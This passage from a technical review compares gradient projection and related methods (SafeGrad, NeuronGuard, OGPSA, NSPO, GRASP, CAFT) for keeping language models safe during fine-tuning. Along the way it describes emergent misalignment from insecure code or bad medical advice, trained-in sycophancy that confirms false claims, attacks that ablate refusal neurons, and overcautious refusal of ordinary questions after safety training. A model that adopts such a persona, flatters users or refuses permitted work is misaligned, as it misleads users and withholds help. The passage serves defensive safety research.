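This limitation may not affect safety fine-tuning much. With only two losses, flipping one sign always passes the test, so by the same theorem a weighted sum of a task loss and a single safety loss reaches the whole front in this model. The problem arises only with three or more tasks, such as a customer's task and two kinds of safety data. It also disappears in a network wide enough to fit every task at once, because any positive weights then give the best result on all of them. But extra width can't help if the data contradict each other, as when a customer's file contains an answer to a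 dangerous request and the safety data contain a refusal.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues also suggest choosing at random between two trained models for each input. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.5 on each objective, lower than C's on both. But half of all harmful requests would then go to the less safe model, which few developers would accept.

### Newer comparisons

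*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted sums with ten specialized methods on three vision datasets. The table shows the average change in performance relative to using a separate model for each task, so higher is better.

| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.14% | −10.62% | −0.97% |
| Best weights from 20 trials | +0.44% | +1.42% | +6.73% |
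| PCGrad | −4.41% | −10.07% | +1.04% |
| MGDA | −5.57% | −22.88% | −0.11% |
| FairGrad | −0.67% | −0.65% | +6.35% |
| AutoScale, one run | +0.37% | +0.03% | +5.67% |

Weights found by search had the best average on every dataset, while equal weights did badly on CityScapes. But the search took 20 runs, at 156 hours each on NuScenes, and some of the advantage may come from having 20 attempts. AutoScale looks for good weights in a single run. During the first fifth of training, it picks weights that balance the gradients, for example by making their lengths similar, then fixes the weights for the rest. Yang and colleagues chose this approach because the best fixed weights tended to produce gradients of similar length. They couldn't use the angle between the gradients to choose weights, because multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change the direction of its gradient.

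The evidence from language models is less favourable to weighted sums. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems. They tried nine ways of combining the objectives, including a linear weighted sum and MGDA but not PCGrad. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine lost accuracy after an early peak while conciseness and clarity improved, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the linear sum lost accuracy in this way, while MGDA and the other gradient-based methods improved all three objectives.

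Lu and Jiang show that, for small steps, an objective improves when its reward covaries positively with the combined score. If the shortest answers score best overall but are more often wrong, training on the combined score lowers accuracy. They saw objectives decline even where the usual gradient measures showed no strong conflict, so projecting out conflicts may not prevent these declines. But their main plots show only one training curve per method, and a different fixed weight might have preserved accuracy.

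### A test on misalignment

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to keep a model aligned while it learns from data that generalizes badly. Each method could use a set of alignment examples less than a quarter the size of the task data. The researchers deliberately left out examples for some of the situations where the bad behaviour appeared.

The simplest method minimized a weighted sum of losses by mixing the alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight. Gradient projection made the task gradient perpendicular to the gradient on the alignment examples before passing it to the optimizer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the task. Another method kept the model's internal activations on the alignment data close to their original values. Two methods constrained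 LoRA adapters, and both did poorly.

The seventh was a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in a text, the penalty compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities p for the next token with the original model's probabilities p₀. One common form is

KL = Σ p₀(t) log( p₀(t) / p(t) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens t. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the alignment example continues with the second. Ordinary training on that example pushes the second token's probability up. If it rises to 0.7 while the first token's falls to 0.2, the ordinary loss drops from 1.61 to 0.36, but the KL penalty rises from 0 to 0.63. Mixing therefore teaches the model to imitate the alignment examples, whereas the penalty teaches it to keep responding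 to them as it did before.

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced general alignment, while giving them more weight improved alignment but worsened performance on the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO achieved the best trade-offs, ahead of gradient projection.

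In the second, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming false claims even when it could produce the right answer. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical skill and honesty, though the KL penalty and the constraint on activations also looked promising. With six training seeds, the error bars were too wide to establish which method was best.

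The KL penalty and the DPO loss are each one term in a weighted sum. So the best methods in the first experiment added a different loss and left the gradients unedited. The choice of loss made more difference than the rule for combining gradients.

### Why narrow alignment data fails

A few hundred examples don't determine what the model should do on other inputs. Azarbal and colleagues illustrated this with a Gemma model that had learned to assign colours to points, depending on a trigger word. They then reversed the colours only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. When they added one food word with the original colours, the model got that word right but still failed on other foods. The rule "reverse everything except this word" fits such data as well as the intended rule does, so a low loss on the alignment examples is weak evidence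 that the model has learned the intended rule.

Adding more words helped. With five from one category, accuracy also rose in some categories that weren't in the added data, but it recovered slowly on words about negative emotions, which were closest in meaning to the reversed ones. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiment, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. Projection has the same weakness because it only protects the behaviour that the alignment examples measure.

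Poor data may also explain why mixing did so badly in the medical experiment. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers noted that the answers didn't come from the model itself and that some were good only compared with a worse alternative. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had more success with mixing on a similar medical dataset. Without any defense, their Qwen2.5-7B model gave misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions. Adding 5% of randomly chosen harmless data, about 270 examples, cut this to 4.42%. Using answers written by the original model did no better, at 4.92%. But the rate fell to 1.48% when they left out refusals and selected examples to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did.

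A KL penalty did almost as well, at 1.58%, but it hurt task performance more. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the task data, where it directly opposes learning anything new. In an arithmetic test with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy and the penalized model at most 1%. These figures come from single runs, and the study didn't include gradient projection.

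### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing these methods requires a tuned trade-off curve for each one. In the sycophancy experiment, projection had only a single point because it had no obvious setting to vary, while the KL penalty had a range of strengths. A developer could give projection such a setting by subtracting only part of the conflicting component, or by requiring a minimum amount of progress on safety, as Priority-Constrained Descent does. A single average can also mislead, because the ranking of methods can depend on how the average is weighted. In the translation experiments, MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but PCGrad won when both languages counted equally.

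Every method also needs its learning rate tuned. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates and found that the choice of which three to try changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. Repeating a run with new seeds, as most studies do, therefore doesn't show whether the baseline had a good learning rate.

The methods should also use the same alignment examples and, ideally, the same safety loss. Projection could use the gradient of the KL penalty instead of that of the ordinary loss on those examples. Comparing this version with a plain KL penalty would separate the effect of editing the gradient from that of choosing a better loss, but none of these studies did so.

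Finally, a fair comparison gives the methods equal computing budgets, including the runs spent on tuning. Computing a separate gradient for each loss slowed training of the translation models from about 12 steps per second to 5. At that speed, Xin and colleagues could instead train a network four times as deep on a weighted sum, which improved both languages. The slowdown is smaller with only two losses. On Cityscapes, PCGrad took 30% longer than equal weighting. If projection works well without tuning, it could use less computing overall than a search over 20 weights.

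## Which gradient should be projected, the task's or the safety objective's?

Projection protects the objective whose gradient it leaves alone. Suppose a developer projects one of two conflicting gradients and then adds the other in full. A small step against the result lowers the second loss as fast as training on that loss alone would. The first loss has no such guarantee. For the toy gradients, (3, 4, 0) for the task and (−1, 0, 0) for safety, a small step of size η has these effects:

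| Gradient projected | Update | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 4, 0) | −22η | +2η |
| Task | (−1, 4, 0) | −13η | −η |
| Safety | (2.36, 4.48, 0) | −25η | +2.36η |

Projecting the safety gradient is worse for safety here than not projecting, because it removes the part that opposed the task gradient. So the choice depends on which loss the developer must keep from rising. A company that fine-tunes a safe model on a customer's file puts safety at risk, so it should project the task gradient. The safety gradient is the one to project when a developer trains a capable model to refuse harmful requests, since that training puts the model's existing skills at risk. These are usually different stages of training, and one model could go through both.

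### Protecting safety from the user's data

SafeGrad is designed for the first situation. It uses the one-sided rule, projecting the task gradient g_task whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient g_safe. It always adds g_safe without projecting it, with a weight ρ (1 by default).

SafeGrad's safety loss is a KL penalty on harmful prompts. When fine-tuning starts, the model is identical to the original, so this loss and its gradient are zero and there is nothing to project. After the first step, the KL gradient points towards undoing that step's effect on the model's answers to harmful prompts. If the next task gradient would move those answers further in the same direction, the two gradients conflict, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient.

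Yi and colleagues measured how the cosine between the task and safety gradients depends on the share of harmful examples in the user's data. It was 0.02 with none, −0.05 at 25%, −0.09 at 50%, −0.13 at 75% and −0.16 when every example was harmful. These cosines are much larger in magnitude than the 0.001 or so typical of two random vectors with a million entries. They are still small, which may explain why projection slows learning of the task so little. Projection removes a share of each step's progress equal to the squared cosine, which is 0.25% at −0.05 and 2.6% at −0.16.

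The main experiment fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that the Llama Guard 3 classifier labelled unsafe. The defences that needed trusted safety examples used 100.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
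|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.90% | 53.80% | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| Lisa (alternates between task and safety data) | 13.10% | 44.50% | 32.84% | 94.08% |
| SafeInstr (mixes in safety examples) | 3.10% | 37.50% | 22.84% | 94.22% |
| BESA (adds a secret safety trigger to prompts) | 5.00% | 22.50% | 15.16% | 93.58% |
| PTST (adds a safety prompt only after training) | 3.70% | 19.70% | 11.70% | 93.39% |
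| SafeGrad | 3.30% | 4.20% | 4.02% | 93.71% |

When 5% of the data was harmful, mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad, but SafeGrad did better as the harmful share grew. SafeGrad also kept the average harmful score below 6% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 53% and 46% after plain fine-tuning.

### How much of the effect comes from projection?

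SafeGrad differs from plain fine-tuning in three ways, since it adds safety data, projects the task gradient and uses a KL loss. With 20% harmful data, the results were:

| Training | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.10% | 94.38% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 32.70% | 93.81% |
| Projection with the ordinary loss on safety examples | 11.70% | 93.69% |
| Projection with the KL loss | 4.40% | 93.46% |

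Projection appears to account for 21 points and the KL loss for 7, but some of the 21 may come from giving safety about ten times as much weight in training. The second row mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 others, which gives safety about a tenth of the task's weight. In the third row, SafeGrad uses a separate safety batch at every step and, at ρ = 1, weights it equally with the task batch.

During a conflict, SafeGrad's update is the same as a weighted sum in which the safety gradient has the weight

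ρ + |cos φ| · |g_task| / |g_safe|

If the two gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, projection raises the weight on the safety gradient from 1 to 1.05, which should hardly matter. If the safety gradient is a hundred times shorter than the task gradient, the same cosine raises that weight from 1 to 6. The second case is plausible once the model reliably refuses the training prompts, but the cosines alone don't show which case applies.

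Varying ρ doesn't settle the question either. With 10% harmful data, raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Projection may provide most of the protection at any weight, or the KL penalty alone may already be strong enough at a weight of 0.5. A run with the KL loss and no projection would distinguish these explanations, but Yi and colleagues don't report one.

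The choice of loss matters when safety data is scarce. With 10 safety examples, the harmful score after projection was 31.5% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. A model can quickly memorize 10 refusals, after which their gradient probably carries little information about other harmful requests.

### Choosing a gradient at random

The near-zero cosine on clean data suggests that projection would rarely interfere with an honest customer's fine-tuning. But *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) scored how fine-tuning gradients affect safety in each layer, and found that they degrade safety on harmless data (grade-school mathematics) as well as on harmful data. A cosine calculated over all parameters can be close to zero even if the gradients conflict in individual layers.

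*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent conflicts on the same sentiment task, with no harmful examples added to the task data. Its safety loss requires more of the model than SafeGrad's, because NeuronGuard is meant to withstand attackers who switch off the neurons responsible for refusals. Every 200 steps, it fits a linear classifier to each layer's activations and picks the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate a harmful request. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with those neurons intact and with them set to zero. A KL term keeps the two sets of outputs similar.

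When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, projects it and leaves the other unchanged. Gao and colleagues randomize so that the method doesn't systematically favor either objective, and project only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. The rule therefore protects the task on about half of the conflicting steps and safety on the rest, but it doesn't guarantee long-run progress on both. The average of the two possible updates is exactly halfway between the plain sum and the PCGrad update. For the toy gradients this average is (0.68, 4.24, 0), and a step against it still raises the safety loss.

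According to the ablation study, choosing at random which gradient to project mainly helps preserve task accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on the sentiment task was 92% with the full method, 59% with the plain sum and 66% when both gradients were projected, as in PCGrad. If steps are small, the full method shouldn't do far better than both variants, because its average update lies halfway between theirs. Guessing would get about 50% on this task, yet SafeInstr, which like the plain sum adds safety data without projection, kept 94% accuracy in the SafeGrad experiments. So the two variants may have failed for another reason, such as unstable training.

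An attack that removes safety neurons succeeded 89% of the time against the undefended Llama model and 4% of the time against the complete NeuronGuard defence, which lowered accuracy by one point. Much of the protection came from training the model to refuse without those neurons, so we can infer little about projection from this result. When Gao and colleagues kept the projection but trained only on ordinary refusals, the attack succeeded 71% of the time.

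### Protecting capability from safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, measure the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score on general benchmarks. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts answered with refusals, its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) rose from 44.8 to 90.5. But its instruction-following score fell from 64.3 to 57.3, and the share of short factual questions it answered correctly fell from 3.3% to 0.8%. The tax was higher when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, which cut its instruction-following score from 67.3 to 41.2.

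Orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA) removes directions that affect general capability from each safety gradient. It estimates these directions from 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. At regular intervals, it samples a small batch from each set, calculates a gradient for each batch and turns the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors. It then projects both vectors out of each safety gradient.

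The reference gradients must be made perpendicular to each other before the safety gradient is projected. Suppose the two reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (3, 4, 2). Subtracting its part along the first gives (0, 4, 2), and then subtracting the part along the second gives (−2, 2, 2), which conflicts with the first. The Gram–Schmidt process avoids this by first subtracting the second reference gradient's part along the first, which leaves (0, 1, 0). Projecting the safety gradient then gives (0, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to both reference gradients.

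Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA projects even when the gradients agree, so it also discards safety updates that would have improved capability. Sun and colleagues prove that the projected gradient gives the steepest decrease in the safety loss of all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. This guarantee, like A-GEM's, covers only small steps and average losses.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B after supervised safety training. Higher is better in every column.

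| Training | Resisting jailbreaks | Refusing toxic requests | Following instructions | Short factual questions | Robustness to altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| Averaged with the original model's weights | 66.7 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 2.2 | 73.8 |
| 10,000 general examples mixed in | 70.4 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 75.4 |
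| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 69.7 |

OGPSA recovered most of the loss in following instructions and all of the loss on factual questions, but almost none of the loss in robustness. It also reduced safety somewhat, though much less than the other two remedies did. With DPO, OGPSA made the same model both safer and more capable. The model scored 72.6 for resisting jailbreaks, compared with 63.6 under plain DPO.

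The headline figure is less informative because it averages the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with very low scores can dominate it. For supervised training followed by DPO, Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA increased this "average gain" over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. On Qwen, 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. On Llama, the factual benchmark contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole increase, and the other nine got slightly worse on average because the model refused fewer toxic requests. Still, Llama's instruction-following score rose from 43.3 to 57.7, so the benefit isn't limited to factual questions.

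### Protecting each layer's outputs

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's activations instead of its gradients to protect capability. The method, NSPO, relies on most of a language model's parameters being in weight matrices. If a layer multiplies its input k by a matrix W, changing W by Δ leaves the output unchanged whenever Δk = 0. The changes that satisfy this for every input in a set form the null space of that set.

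NSPO runs 1,000 examples of common-sense tasks, mathematics and programming through the original model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the examples use that direction. NSPO keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, puts them in a matrix Û and replaces the layer's safety gradient G with

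G' = G Û Ûᵀ

For example, if the general inputs to a layer always have the form (a, b, 0), the projection keeps only the third column of the gradient. Training can then change the layer's response to (1, 0, 2) but not to (1, 1, 0). The method therefore works only if harmful prompts produce layer inputs with components in directions that general tasks hardly use.

In the ideal case, this guarantee is much stronger than OGPSA's. It doesn't require small steps, and if it holds in every layer, the model's outputs on the reference examples don't change, however long training lasts. But 1,000 examples contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so few directions are likely to be completely unused, and the cut-off makes the protection approximate.

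Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse. This is true of any orthogonal projection, because the inner product of a gradient and its projection is the squared length of the projection, which is never negative. The result still holds when the projection is zero, in which case the model learns nothing.

They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The reward came from a safety classifier, and the training prompts were all about safety. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B with those of three earlier methods. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns show the percentage of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy.

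| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% | 24.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% | 44.6% | 21.8% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 24.4% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% | 22.2% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% | 24.1% |

W-DOOR, which trains the model to refuse and to unlearn harmful answers, made it about as safe as NSPO did but greatly reduced its performance in mathematics. BFPO, which also learns from data on helpfulness, preserved capability but improved safety much less. On Llama-3-8B, NSPO lowered the HarmBench figure from 7.5% to 0.2%, and its largest capability loss was about three points, on a test of general instructions.

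These baselines use different training algorithms, so comparing NSPO with GRPO is a better test of projection. GRPO without any constraint made the models safe but damaged their general skills, while adding its usual KL penalty preserved those skills but made the safety gains much smaller. NSPO, which replaces the penalty with projection, did well on both safety and general skills. The SafeGrad experiments lack this kind of control. However, Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with only one version of the penalty, so a tuned one might have come closer to NSPO's results. They also report the penalty's strength inconsistently, as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

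Activations can also help protect safety from the task. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is spread over many weights, so freezing the most important ones isn't enough. They rewrite each weight matrix in coordinates based on its inputs from safety examples, then freeze the coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive. Under plain gradient descent, freezing perpendicular coordinates is the same as projecting them out of the gradient. They tested Llama-2-7B on direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average harm score was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 with 10% of the original weights frozen, and 18.4 with 50% frozen. With 10% of the new coordinates frozen, it was 14.7.

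### Data and computing costs

All four methods need far less reference data than a typical fine-tuning run uses, but their computing costs differ widely.

| Method | Reference data | Extra computation | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | 100 harmful prompts with refusals | A safety gradient and a forward pass of the original model at every step | 3.8 times the memory-hours of plain fine-tuning |
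| NeuronGuard | 750 harmful and 750 benign prompts | A safety gradient at every step, with and without the ablated neurons; new classifiers every 200 steps | Same order of magnitude as no defence |
| OGPSA | 200 helpful and 200 truthful examples | Two reference gradients every 5 steps (DPO) or 30 steps (supervised training) | 61% more time than plain safety training |
| NSPO | 1,000 general examples | Forward passes and a matrix decomposition before training; one projection per layer at each step | 5% to 8% more time per step and about 3 GB more memory than GRPO without a penalty |

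With the ordinary safety loss, which doesn't require the original model, SafeGrad uses only twice the memory-hours of plain fine-tuning. NSPO needs no extra backward passes, and its steps were about a fifth faster than those of GRPO with a KL penalty. OGPSA must store two vectors, each with one number per trained parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 14 GB per vector at 16 bits per number. OGPSA still took less time than mixing in 10,000 general examples (2 hours 56 minutes versus 4 hours 5 minutes), though plain safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes.

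### What happens when the reference data is narrow?

For NSPO, the choice of examples determines which directions remain free for safety training. A mixture of common-sense tasks, mathematics and programming preserved general skills better than any one of them alone. Using more examples also preserved skills better, but made the model less safe. Niu and colleagues explain that more data leaves a smaller null space, and so less room for safety training.

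OGPSA doesn't have this trade-off, because extra examples only improve the estimates of the same two directions. But those directions go out of date as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, before DPO, the model answered 1.5% of factual questions correctly, about the same as without projection. Recalculating them every five steps raised this to 3.4%.

Narrow reference data had mixed effects on OGPSA. With DPO, using only the helpfulness examples left the factual score at 1.9%, while using only the truthfulness examples raised it to 3.2%. Instruction following was best with both sets of examples, at 63.4, compared with 62.5 and 61.7 with one set. The researchers report no error bars, and that difference may be noise, since the same score moved between 61.2 and 64.3, with no clear trend, when they changed only the number of examples.

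In another test, the reference data for supervised safety training was only 200 school mathematics problems. The factual score still rose from 0.8% to 3.4%, and instruction following from 57.3 to 60.6, with no loss in resistance to jailbreaks. Arithmetic problems contain few of the facts covered by the factual benchmark. Training on refusals may have made the model decline ordinary questions, and the gradient from any task that requires an answer may oppose this tendency. Counting how often the model declined factual questions, rather than answering them wrongly, would test this.

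## Can an unwanted direction be found and projected out?

The methods in the previous section take their directions from examples that a developer has chosen, such as harmful prompts with refusals, so they work only for problems the developer expects. Emergent misalignment was unexpected. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), instead looks for the unwanted direction in the fine-tune itself and needs no examples of good or bad behaviour.

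### How GRASP works

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on the flawed data in the ordinary way, with LoRA adapters.
2. Find the largest component of the weight change ΔW that each adapter produced.
3. Discard the adapters and fine-tune the original model again on the same data, subtracting that component from every gradient.

Stage 2 uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

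ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors have length 1, and the singular values σ get smaller from left to right. Each term describes one change in the layer's behaviour. The layer picks up the part of its input that lies along v and adds to its output along u, with strength σ. GRASP stores u₁ and v₁ for every adapted matrix. In stage 3 it replaces the matrix's gradient G with

G' = G − (u₁ᵀGv₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

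If u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0) and G has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), then G' has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 4), so only one entry changes. Training can still teach the layer to produce output along u₁ from other inputs, or output in other directions from v₁. The 32-billion-parameter model in the main experiment had 448 adapted matrices, so GRASP blocked 448 input-output pairs, one per matrix. The subtraction takes almost no time, but the extra fine-tuning run roughly doubles the compute.

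### Three assumptions and two theorems

The argument that the largest component should be the unwanted one starts from how people build datasets. The insecure-code examples cover many vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords, but they all came from a prompt for subtle, hidden flaws. Each example therefore teaches a different piece of the task but the same malicious persona. Over thousands of examples, the persona's gradients add up, while the task's gradients spread over many directions.

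To make this precise, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each example's gradient into a persona part and a task part, and assume three things:

- **Coherence.** The persona part has the same form, u_S v_Sᵀ, in every example. Only its strength varies, around an average of a.
- **Complexity.** The average task gradient has length m, spread about evenly over r perpendicular components. What remains is independent noise.
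- **Surprise.** The persona is much stronger than the task (a is much larger than m), and stronger than the noise left after averaging. The reasoning is that the pretrained model didn't expect this persona to accompany this task, so the persona produces larger errors and larger gradients.

The first theorem says how well the top singular vectors match the persona:

|u₁·u_S| |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − noise

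The left side is 1 if the match is perfect, and the noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. If the persona is twice as strong as the task and the task has 100 components, the bound is 0.9 before noise. If they are equally strong and the task has only four components, the bound is 0, which is uninformative. The bound is uninformative whenever a is at most 2m/√r. This may happen when the training data presents insecure code as teaching material, because a model already expects a teacher to show such code.

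According to the second theorem, projection then removes nearly all of the persona part from later gradients. It removes at most about 1/√r of the average task gradient, where r is the number of task components, or about 10% for a task with 100 components.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard the empty bound as an advantage, since the theorem makes no claim when no spurious factor dominates. But GRASP always subtracts the largest component of the weight change, even if that component represents the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the singular vectors and looking for a clear gap after the first singular value. In their two smaller experiments, σ₁ was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large as σ₂, and it accounted for 60% and 63% of the squared size of the weight change. Such a gap shows that one component dominates, but a simple task or a writing style shared by all the examples would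 also produce a gap.

The proof also treats ΔW as a plain sum of gradients. Real training recalculates the gradients as the model changes and passes them through AdamW, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that this brought back little of the blocked component.

### Blocking new reliance on a feature or deleting it

The main alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT removes an unwanted direction u from the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer as the model reads a text. At chosen layers, it replaces each activation h with h − (h·u)u, so the model trains without the feature that u represents. After training, the developer turns the ablation off. To find candidates for u, researchers analyse the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation,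 or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features. They then choose which directions to remove.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that CAFT with PCA directions cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

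CAFT also changes gradients, because training differentiates through its projection. Later layers don't receive the feature, and no gradient flows back to earlier layers through it. Unlike GRASP, CAFT also blocks the model's existing use of the feature during training. Suppose a feature has the value 2 on some input and the next layer gives it a weight of 0.5, so that it contributes 1 to the output. GRASP keeps the weight at 0.5 throughout training, so the model can still use the feature. Under CAFT, the contribution is 0 during training and returns to 1 afterwards. If the task needs that contribution, other weights may learn to supply it, and the total becomes 2 when the projection is removed.

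Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a developer should remove the spurious correlation and leave the feature alone. A model may need its representation of malicious code to write about security. But GRASP leaves more ways around it than CAFT does. Earlier layers could raise the feature's value from 2 to 4, which would double its effect without changing the protected weight. Under CAFT, raising the feature doesn't lower the training loss, so the gradient doesn't push earlier layers to raise it.

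### Results on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples and sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They scored the answers in two ways. Their "CAFT protocol" counts an answer as misaligned if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Their "Betley protocol" counts every answer below 30 for alignment, including incoherent text and code. The second name is misleading because Betley and colleagues' own criterion, as Drake and Eberstadt describe it, also requires a coherence score of 50.

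The task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 held-out coding prompts. The aim was a model that had learned to write insecure code but behaved well elsewhere. The original model scored 39.9%.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, unfiltered | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
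| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The researchers found the labelled direction by having a judge sort the plain fine-tune's answers into aligned and misaligned ones, then taking the difference between the two groups' average activations. They projected this direction out of the gradients. After one epoch (a pass through the data), this had almost removed the misalignment, but the model had learned only 72% of what plain fine-tuning taught it about insecure code. After two epochs, it had learned the task, but the misalignment had returned. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the persona through other directions. The model also learned more slowly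 with GRASP, but after three epochs it had 97% of the gain from plain fine-tuning and still produced no misaligned answers.

GRASP lowered the unfiltered score from 59.1% to 0.0%. Most of the answers behind the 59.1% didn't count under the stricter protocol, presumably because they were incoherent or contained code. The top component, which GRASP removed, therefore seems to have encoded a tendency to give such answers to ordinary questions as well as a persona.

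The evidence is limited. Finding no misaligned answers in 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the result covers only these eight questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no control that projects out another large component, such as the top one from a fine-tune on secure code. The CAFT rows lack unfiltered scores, so they probably come from the original CAFT experiments, whose training details may differ.

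The table also has no plain one-epoch fine-tune, so the labelled direction's good result after one epoch may be partly due to the short training run. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed misalignment through training in 12 open models and found that it appears late, after the model has nearly learned the main task. Their finding also suggests that stopping training early could be a simpler remedy. In their tests with medical data, early stopping avoided a related problem, a general loss of truthfulness, in 67% of cases.

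Drake and Eberstadt ran the missing random control for ablating activations. They removed a single direction, calculated from misaligned and aligned answers, while training adapters for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The two models wrote insecure code at similar rates, 8.0% and 10.4%. So the choice of direction mattered, though they also ran each method only once.

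### Medical advice and political drift

The other two GRASP experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B. One trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. The task score here, from 0 to 5, measured how closely the model's medical answers followed the instructions used to generate the bad advice.

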